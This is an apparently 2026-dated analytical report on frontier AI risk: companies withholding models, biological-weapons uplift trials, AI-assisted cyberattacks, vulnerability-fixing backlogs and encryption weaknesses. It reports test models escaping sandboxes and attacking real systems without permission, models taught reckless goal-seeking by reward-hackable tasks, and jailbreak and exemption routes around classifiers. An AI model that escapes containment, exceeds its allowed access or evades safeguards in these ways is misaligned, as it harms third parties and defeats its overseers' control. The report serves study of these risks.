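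OpenAI now runs some of its checks earlier. Astra had to pass a set of alignment tests before staff could use it as a coding agent, and only a limited group could use it at first. These checks still come after much of the training, during which a model may already run code and use tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now also monitors all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Its earlier monitoring did not cover all of this work.

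### Three models that companies held back

If racing always won, companies would release their best models as soon as they could. In 2026 they held back at least three.

| Model | What the company did | Reason it gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April) | Gave access only to trusted defenders | A large jump in its ability to attack software | OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a public model, did about as well in AISI's cyber tests |
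| Model 2 (Anthropic, August) | Kept it for internal use | It was an exploratory version never meant for release | Staff used it heavily |
| Astra (OpenAI, August) | Delayed parts of its development and release | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber abilities | OpenAI confirmed the abilities and released Astra on 3 September with limits on advanced cyber work |

Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company giving up sales because of what its tests found. Anthropic released a model of this class to the general public only in June, when it had Fable 5's classifiers ready. By then its restraint had lost some of its effect, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which had similar hacking ability. AISI gave both models 95 hacking challenges, and GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of the hardest ones compared with 69 percent for Mythos Preview, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Heavily Hyped Mythos Preview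 In New Cybersecurity Tests*. OpenAI's safeguards made the release of GPT-5.5 less dangerous than an open release would have been.

Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 is weak evidence of restraint. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and it gave no safety reason for withholding this one. A company that wants to win the race might well reserve its best model for its own researchers to save the computing power that customers would use.

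The Astra delay is better evidence. On 7 August, the day after reaching its conclusion, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. After an earlier accident in testing, it had also paused part of its training of new models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

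OpenAI then classed Astra as Critical, the highest level in its framework, relying on its specialists' results, including the browser attack. The outside evidence alone might not have required that level, since the security company Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target in its tests. A company determined to release quickly could have used Irregular's finding to argue for a lower level.

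Only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI shortened the delay by restricting access to the most dangerous features, so that it could sell the rest of the model. At first only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cyber work, with wider access for defenders to follow. These cases show that companies will accept delays of weeks or a couple of months, but nobody has yet seen one accept a year's delay while a rival caught up.

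### Protecting a model when an ability cannot be ruled out

OpenAI acted on 7 August before it knew whether Astra had crossed the threshold. Several developers take the same precaution and apply the stronger protections as soon as they can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. Proof can take months, especially for biology, where the best evidence comes from trials in real laboratories. OpenAI also treats Astra as High for biological weapons as a precaution, and says further laboratory studies may change this.

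The rule makes a rushed release less dangerous. A developer that skips the slow tests must assume its model has the dangerous abilities, so it can release sooner only with stricter safeguards. Anthropic made this trade when it launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked nearly all biology questions.

The rule works only if the stronger protection is ready. A developer can turn on a broad classifier within days, but it can't put SL4 security in place that quickly. If the same rule had applied to automated research, Anthropic's growing doubts in 2026 would have required a level of weight protection that the company did not have, and it would have had to stop using its best models or break the rule.

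As tests saturate, developers will also be able to rule out fewer dangerous abilities. The rule then applies to every new model and no longer helps developers identify which ones need extra care. OpenAI has no level above Critical, so if a later model is much more dangerous than Astra, the company will need another way to decide how much more protection that model needs.

The developer also decides what counts as ruling out a dangerous ability and when its protections are good enough. OpenAI's leaders approved Astra's safeguards on the advice of an internal group, using a report that the public can read only in summary. The clause on competitors in OpenAI's framework gives the company further leeway. The rule also applies only to abilities that somebody has thought to test.

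### When models under test attacked real systems

In the summer of 2026, AI models attacked real computer systems during tests of their hacking abilities. OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The disclosure prompted a search in which Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models, which it reported on 30 July. On 4 August, AISI reported another incident from its own tests.

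Anthropic's cases happened because an outside testing company had left internet access open by mistake. The models had been told that they had no access, and in one case the imaginary target had the same name as a real website. AISI had given its models internet access on purpose. It ran one challenge 122 times in late July, and in ten of those runs a model acted against real targets without permission. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious one, the model tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. If every run carried the same risk, a tester who ran the challenge only ten times would have had about a 43 percent chance of seeing no unauthorized action.

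These accidents happen partly because a good evaluation requires testers to switch off the model's safeguards to find out what it can do, give it hard or even impossible tasks, and run it thousands of times. OpenAI thinks the safeguards on its public service would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. The most informative tests therefore need the strongest containment.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company was "largely relying on a single layer of defense" for its tests, namely the way the test environment was set up. In April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new features, which suggests that it did not care only about speed. But that effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

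Anthropic also suspects that training tasks which reward cheating taught the models to pursue a goal recklessly. By spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped changing the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. To test its suspicion, it later trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not behave nearly as badly.

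Both companies have since added protection. OpenAI isolates risky work so that one compromised program can't by itself reach the internet, and its monitoring alerts staff, who have to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it watches. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations of unreleased models and built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape. It now asks outside testers with less restricted models to:

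- keep the model off the internet unless the test requires it, and check this before every evaluation
- have the model try to break out of the sandbox under close supervision before the real test starts
- confirm that the task can be solved
- state in the prompt what the model may and may not do
- monitor each run and stop it if the model goes out of bounds

AISI has evidence that clear instructions make Astra less likely to attack targets outside a test. It put Astra in a simulated hacking test where the internet seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so these rates may not hold in real use.

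Racing can't fully explain the accidents, because AISI, a government body with no model to sell, also had one. All three organisations seem to have underestimated how far a model would go to finish a task. But short testing windows will make the new precautions harder to follow. Anthropic wants testers to spend a long time trying to break their own sandbox before they begin testing, which is difficult for a tester who has only three days.

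## The biological weapons risk that remains

Three days of testing can't show whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, because the laboratory work alone takes weeks or months. Developers' knowledge of this risk comes mostly from a few trials, many of them with older models, and from estimates that multiply several guesses.

Anthropic divides the risk into two threats. In the first, a person or small group with basic technical training, such as a science degree, uses a model to make a known type of weapon. In the second, a well-resourced team that includes experts, possibly working for a state, makes a new biological agent that could do more damage than any natural pandemic. The second threat could kill far more people, although far fewer could attempt it. For now, Anthropic concentrates on agents with pandemic potential. It thinks a chemical catastrophe would probably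 require many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities chances to notice.

### Trials on paper

In a 2025 uplift trial, Anthropic gave participants two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, some with an AI model and others with only the internet. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25 percent on average, compared with 42 percent (plus or minus 11 points) for people using Claude Sonnet 4 without its safeguards and 63 percent (plus or minus 13) for people using Claude Opus 4. The Opus 4 average was about 2.5 times the internet group's. Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 protections was 2.8 times, which was within the margin of error, and the company applied the protections anyway. Even with Opus 4, every participant made critical errors.

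In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe earlier trials as extremely small, some with 8 to 10 participants. They recruited 57 novices. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using models and only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long computer task, with or without models.

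Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

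Trials with experts are more informative about the second threat. In a trial that Anthropic reported in February 2026, biologists with doctorates used Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a protocol for a difficult virology task. Their protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic was willing to rule out the higher level of danger if the average was at least 1.8.

Anthropic also ran two expert trials for Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic scenario. Biologists with a model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. But no participant produced a plan that was both much better because of the model and realistic enough to carry out, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the model's system card.

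### The laboratory trial

Few studies have tested whether models help people carry out laboratory work, not just plan it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier laboratory studies were short or had ten or fewer participants. Its own trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, had 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

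Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet.

Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five in the internet group (6.6 percent). On the task of growing cells, 69 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group did get further within the tasks, and had more people finish than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

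So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which makes it weak evidence that models don't help. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 percent of novices could complete a task without a model, about 28 percent could do it with one, though the true figure might be anywhere from 15 to 52 percent.

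Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report cites an uplift of 1.42 times from a study of 2025 models, and the figure matches this trial. He is not very worried by an uplift of that size, but he would worry about a tenfold increase, or about models that enable people to do something they could not otherwise do at all. A ratio is a poor measure of the second case, because the chance of success without the model is zero.

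The result surprised people who study the subject. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues report forecasts that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the model group would complete the core tasks. Several people lowered their risk estimates somewhat after seeing the results, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026).

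### Why a trial ages quickly

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. According to METR, preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year, while a developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. When Anthropic cited the trial's result in August 2026, it already had Mythos 5, which is far more capable than anything the participants used.

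A modest improvement in a model can also greatly increase a whole project's chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has three steps and a novice with a model succeeds at them 70, 20 and 40 percent of the time. The chance of finishing is 5.6 percent. If the next model raises the middle figure to 60 percent and changes nothing else, the chance of finishing triples to 16.8 percent. The trial had a similar weak step, assembling DNA, for which models often gave novices wrong information. Hong and colleagues point out that newer specialised tools make fewer such mistakes, and warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

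Users may get better at working with models too. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although a photograph might have helped the model identify a problem. Newer models also leave less for the user to do. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes AI agents that do some biological design work themselves and let experts test many more designs than before.

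The internet group's results will stay useful for longer because they show how often novices succeed without a model, which gives later trials a baseline. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year. This one cost $1.9 million, but adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

Trials with expert teams are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is hard to measure. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic's evidence on new weapons depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. The most recent automated test its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

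Anthropic has become less sure that its models fall below the threshold for new weapons. It concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. When it later released Fable 5.1, it still held the judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards.

### Anthropic's estimate for new agents

A trial can't measure how likely a state is to make and use a new weapon, so Anthropic's August report multiplies rough probabilities. Mowshowitz gives them as:

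- a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given actor makes an attempt
- a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19
- a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or releases it by accident

For one actor, multiplying the lowest figures gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 200,000 per decade. Multiplying the highest gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 500. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the total risk and cites others as low as 1 in 20,000. Ten actors would reproduce both totals almost exactly, but ten is only an inference from the arithmetic, since Mowshowitz gives no number and asks how many actors there are.

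Within these ranges, the chance of an attempt and the chance of success can each change the answer tenfold, while the chance of use can change it only fourfold. But the figure for attempts may be too low for some actors. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. The table shows how hypothetical changes affect the total for a decade.

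| Assumption | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ranges, ten actors | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |
| AI doubles the chance of success | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Thirty actors instead of ten | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 17 |
| A 50 percent chance of use | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Three of the ten are certain to attempt it | 1 in 650 | 1 in 14 |

Mowshowitz thinks the figures for attempts and for use are too low. He thinks large nations would be much more likely to try if they believed they could succeed. He only raises questions about the figure for success, asking how many attempts each actor can make and whether the figure depends on how much AI helps. He calls the figure for use "crazy low", especially for accidents, and would not put the risk that low even in a world without AI.

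He is most convincing about attempts, though a state with a weapons programme may not be trying to make something worse than COVID-19. It might prefer a weapon that would not spread back to its own population. His point about accidents is harder to rebut, since a state can release an agent without deciding to use it.

He also objects to treating the top of such a range as a cautious estimate, because the whole calculation might be wrong. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it is badly wrong, in which case the true risk is 10 percent per decade. This alone adds 1 percentage point to the estimated risk, which is 200 times Anthropic's low figure.

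Even the low figure matters when the harm is this large. Anthropic cites estimates of 7 to 13 million excess deaths from COVID-19 and thinks a new agent could do at least ten times as much damage. If that means ten times the deaths, a risk of 1 in 20,000 amounts to 3,500 to 6,500 expected deaths per decade, and a risk of 1 in 50 amounts to 1.4 to 2.6 million. These totals include the risk that would exist without AI. If AI doubled the chance of success and changed nothing else, it would account for half of the expected deaths.

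### Whether knowledge is the real barrier

Sceptics think a lack of information is a smaller obstacle to an attacker than the others. The attacker also has to want to kill a great many people, get materials and equipment, and learn to work with them.

The Active Site trial did not test the first of these, because participants had a laboratory and a stock of supplies. Hong and colleagues caution that their results don't show that a novice could set up a working laboratory. But materials are a weaker barrier than they could be. Companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and orders, though the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that not all private companies are required to. AI might also help an attacker get around such obstacles. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a future system that helps plan an attack and avoid detection,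 and others that identify dangerous viruses or coach people in the laboratory.

On skill, the trial only partly supports the sceptics. About 94 percent of the participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, with or without a model. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on such hands-on knowledge. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. His case involved a bomb rather than a virus and is weak evidence of what the average novice could do, but an attack needs only one such determined person.

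Lack of intent may be the strongest barrier. Terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and their attacks have caused few casualties. Mowshowitz agrees that very few people want to carry out such attacks, and thinks probably nobody will until long after models make it possible. But a model that teaches the necessary skills increases the number of people who could. If one person in a million would make a weapon given the ability, there is about a 3 percent chance that a group of 30,000 capable people includes such a person, while a group of three million would include about three on average.

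The sceptics' case is much stronger for novices than for a state's weapons programme, which already has laboratories, supplies and trained staff. The programme would still have to decide to make a new agent and solve the scientific problems, and AI could help with the science. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first. A reassuring trial with undergraduates is weak evidence about how much AI helps experts.

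### Which routes carry the risk

Anthropic's February report compares the likelihood of different ways to misuse its models but gives no percentages. Anthropic considers a universal jailbreak that anyone can find online the most likely route, because it expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It knew of no such jailbreak for its classifiers between May 2025 and February 2026. It considered the other routes less likely, including finding or buying a private jailbreak, abusing an exemption, and stealing the weights.

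One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users had exemptions in February. Anthropic also offers a version without the classifiers on classified US networks to people with security clearances, which millions of people hold. Classifiers may also not be running where they should be. The Next Web reported an eleven-month gap in their use on Anthropic's feedback platforms.

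The ranking covers only Anthropic's models, so it leaves out open-weight ones, which are probably the main route for novices. Anthropic first could not rule out that a model would give serious help with known biological weapons in May 2025, when it released Opus 4. If open-weight models trail by four to ten months, the best ones now match closed models from some time between February and August 2026. Unless they are unusually weak in biology, anyone can download a model at least as helpful as Opus 4 and train away its refusals. Their developers may have left dangerous material out of the training data, which would reduce the risk. Anthropic tested open-weight models on simulated tasks involving intelligence work and conventional weapons, and usually placed them between its Sonnet and Mythos-class models, but this is only indirect evidence of their ability in biology.

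A state's weapons programme has more options. It can disguise its questions to the developer's service as ordinary research, though Fable 5's classifiers now block most professional biology. Stealing the weights would give it the model without those classifiers. Anthropic removes some dangerous material from the training data, but thinks a sophisticated thief could plausibly undo this with further training. For now, a stolen model would also help more than an open-weight one, since Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help such a programme. The table's split of the risk is a rough judgement because the evidence doesn't support precise shares.

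| Route | Known agents, people with basic training | New agents, well-resourced teams |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Perhaps a third, through jailbreaks, exemptions and unprotected routes | A substantial part, through questions that look like ordinary research |
| Stolen weights | Very little, unless the thief publishes them | Probably the largest part while the best closed models are well ahead |
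| Open-weight models | Probably more than half | A smaller part, growing as these models improve |

Security near SL4 would therefore protect much better against the second threat than against the first. If open-weight models trail by the usual lag, they will match Mythos 5 by about April 2027, and after that, guarding its weights will do little to keep its biological abilities from a weapons programme.

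## The cyberattack risk that remains

Most evidence on biological weapons comes from trials, but attackers already use AI models to break into computers, and developers catch some of them. The most detailed records come from Anthropic, so they mainly cover attackers it noticed using its models.

### What attackers have done with AI

The operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 ranged from state espionage to one person's political campaign.

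| Operators | Targets | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies, whom public reports link to the state hacking group Midnight Blizzard | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe, including ministries and drone makers | Ran fake login pages, broke into accounts, and rebuilt malware whenever security software detected it |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, criminals who steal data and demand payment | Software providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Searched for leaked passwords and keys, then copied data from the systems they opened |
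| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | About 50 companies, schools and government agencies | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock and wrote attacks that used them |
| A Russian-speaking criminal group | Hotel booking sites, then about 30 AI companies in four days | Scouted targets and tested attacks in parallel |
| One French-speaking activist | European political parties, media and think tanks | Helped exploit an undocumented WordPress flaw on at least four websites |

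All the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models rather than the more capable Fable or Mythos. In most of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack itself. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen. One ShinyHunters affiliate copied login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

Security companies normally slow hackers down by learning to recognise their malware, which forces the hackers to write new malware. The Russian group's agents kept checking whether security products had detected the group's tools. If a product had detected one, the agents altered the tool until that product no longer detected it, so the defenders gained little time.

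The students' operation suggests that skill is becoming a weaker barrier. In one month it produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment. RAND's experts had given amateurs at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding with such an attack in 2024. One of the students had interned at a security company, so they were not complete beginners, but they were far from a professional agency.

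Some attackers are hard to spot because they use other people's accounts. For a month, the activist used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which made the attacks look like those customers' ordinary traffic. According to the security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company caught several attacks only by comparing many requests over time. It is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days.

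### Whether misuse is getting more serious

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such attacks are. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is broader, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

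Most users wanted help with preparation. Sixty-nine percent used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, while only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) used it to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Those 54 accounts scored 56.4 on average, almost 10 points above the overall average. Users' technical skill was a poor predictor of their scores.

A rise like this can appear even if attackers don't change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 minor and 200 serious attackers are active in each half of the year. In the first half, the company catches 10 percent of the minor attackers and 20 percent of the serious ones, so a third of the accounts it bans are serious (40 of 120). In the second half, better detection lets it catch half of the serious attackers, but still only 10 percent of the minor ones. The serious share of banned accounts rises to 56 percent (100 of 180).

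Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also selected accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably favours longer and more ambitious operations. Their score measures how worrying an account is, and someone who writes working malware can score highly without a known victim. The rise is therefore weak evidence of more damage, but better evidence that attackers are using AI more during break-ins, because requests for help finding accounts inside a network and copying data out also became more common.

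### Whether more known flaws mean more attacks

If AI were making attacks much easier, attackers should be exploiting more software flaws. The public catalogue of flaws, known as CVE, has grown. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, compared with another tracker's figure of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws, and finds that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent.

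In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026) found 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of the year. That was 10 percent more than in the previous six months, while new entries rose by 45 percent. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent. Garrity calls the effect of AI so far "real but modest".

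If the share of flaws that attackers exploit holds steady while the total grows, the number of exploited flaws still rises. If 1.4 percent applies to all 100,222 entries, attackers have exploited about 1,400 of them. That would include about 900 since the end of June, at more than twice the monthly rate of the first half of the year.

Google's count of exploited flaws has also risen, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, or about two-thirds more per month (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already have a fix, possibly by using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program. In Garrity's figures, the median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80.

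These counts are incomplete because evidence of an attack often appears months or years later. A flaw in an obscure website plugin also counts the same as one in every bank's software. The catalogue has no entries for stolen passwords or keys, which were the starting point for most of the ShinyHunters break-ins. The figures are evidence against a sudden wave of AI-driven attacks on software flaws, but they are little help in estimating how much harm AI has done.

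### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

A flaw becomes harmless only after someone has found it, confirmed it, written a fix and persuaded users to install it. AI has greatly sped up the first step. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that on one academic test, models found under 20 percent of the flaws in early 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026.

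The later steps have not kept up. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to Mythos models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's public dashboard tracks the flaws its models have found in open-source projects (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
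| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, some without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in a published update | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses a lower figure of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. That figure counts the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, whereas the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the ledger also lists 4,866 flaws that Anthropic has reported but nobody has marked as fixed, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings.

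Neither total fully measures the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without any record in the ledger, and that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. But even the more favourable count shows a large backlog. If all 629 fixes came in the seven months since the project began, maintainers fixed about 90 a month. At that rate, the other 4,458 reported flaws would take about four years to fix, although many of the reports are recent.

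Part of the delay comes from checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Anthropic has too few people to confirm what its models find, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 25 such reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

Writing the fix is also hard to automate. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom succeeded. They often blocked one way of exploiting a flaw but left others open, or changed how the program behaved. Six difficult cases can't show how well models would repair simpler flaws, but they suggest that skilled engineers will still be needed to fix some of the most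 dangerous ones.

The backlog is itself worth stealing. Anthropic does not publish a flaw's type or the program it affects until the flaw's disclosure period ends. A thief who got the underlying reports would have a list of thousands of possible ways into widely used software, without needing the model or the computing power to run it.

### Why early access for defenders depends on security

Defenders use the same skill as attackers, since they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. They also have some advantages. A company can search its code before customers run it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. But an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Garrity expects better models to help defenders more than attackers. Guru and colleagues expect the same in the long run but warn of a difficult transition.

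Early access is meant to make that transition safer by giving defenders a strong model before attackers have one. In a hypothetical case, defenders find a flaw on the first day and need 120 days to confirm it, fix it and get the fix installed.

| When attackers get a similar model | Days they can use the flaw |
|---|---|
| After 10 days, by stealing the weights | 110 |
| After 60 days, when a competitor releases one | 60 |
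| After 150 days, when an open-weight model catches up | 0 |

If the flaw first waits 90 days for someone to check it, attackers have 60 days even in the last case. Something similar happened to much of the open-source software in Glasswing. The open-weight GLM-5.3 gave attackers comparable abilities within about five months of the project's start. On 8 September, around the end of that period, VulnCheck counted only 202 fixes in the ledger.

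Attackers may also get in through the programme. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic merged its schemes for defenders into three levels of access in October. Wider access helps more defenders but also creates more accounts to steal. The group that attacked 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model and failed, but contractors did get unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April.

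Anthropic could cut off the contractors, but not a state with a stolen copy of the weights. Such a state could look for the same flaws as the defenders and exploit them while the defenders' reports awaited review.

### What a thief could learn about encryption

Encryption protects messages and payments with mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard to solve. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The newer US post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

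*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the discovery and advised people to assume it affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Those two families of cryptography protect much of the internet. A weakness in the mathematics is harder to fix than a bug in one program, because every product that relies on the method has to switch to another. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now but have moved the deadline up to the first half of 2027.

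A mathematical method may fit in a few pages, so someone who stole the finding would not need the model. A thief who took the unreleased model instead might rediscover the weakness, look for others, and try to turn a theoretical attack into a practical one. The two companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but according to their own accounts or outside reviews, neither could reliably stop a state from stealing them.

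Secrecy also matters for messages people have already sent. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Suppose a company replaces its encryption in mid-2027 and needs its messages to stay secret for ten years. If an adversary has a practical attack by 2030, it can read everything it recorded before the switch, including messages that should have stayed secret for another seven years. A thief who made that attack possible sooner would expose more messages while they were still sensitive.

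Two companies made the discovery separately, so others will probably make it too, which limits how long secrecy can help. The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. But even a few months of secrecy are useful when much of the internet has to replace its encryption.

The warning may help adversaries by revealing that there is something to find. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the companies struggled to alert people without causing panic or giving too much away. On 2 December the NSA called for the switch to quantum-resistant encryption to be sped up immediately, and a separate government statement the same day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". The two positions are compatible because replacing encryption takes years and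 researchers expect the attacks to improve, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

### The missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for known weapons, new weapons, sabotage by a misaligned model and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The August risk report therefore has no chapter or rating for cyberattacks, although cyber abilities were the biggest cause of changes in the report, according to the security blog's summary.

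There are plausible reasons for leaving cyberattacks out of the policy. The policy is about catastrophes, and in most recorded attacks the attackers stole data or money. Cyber ability also grows gradually, so any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and it might keep good tools from defenders who need them. Anthropic has also acted without a threshold, by holding back Mythos Preview and adding cyber classifiers to Fable 5.

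But Anthropic is free to decide differently next time, when a competitor may be closer. OpenAI's framework does cover cyber abilities, and its Critical rating for Astra required the company to have matching protections. Cyber risk also extends beyond stolen data, since an attack on a power grid or a hospital network could kill people.

The omission also leaves a gap between the existing categories. When Mythos 5 attacked real targets without permission in AISI's tests, Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned models. If the model carried out the same attack on a criminal's orders, it would not be misaligned, and the harm would fall under none of the four thresholds. The policy recommends no level of weight security for a model that is dangerous mainly because it can hack.

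A useful threshold would have to be higher than what open-weight models can do, or it would restrict abilities that anyone can download. GLM-5.3 can already build working attacks by itself, so Anthropic would have to keep raising the threshold as open-weight models improve.

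## Whether a small safety team should put state theft or misaligned models first

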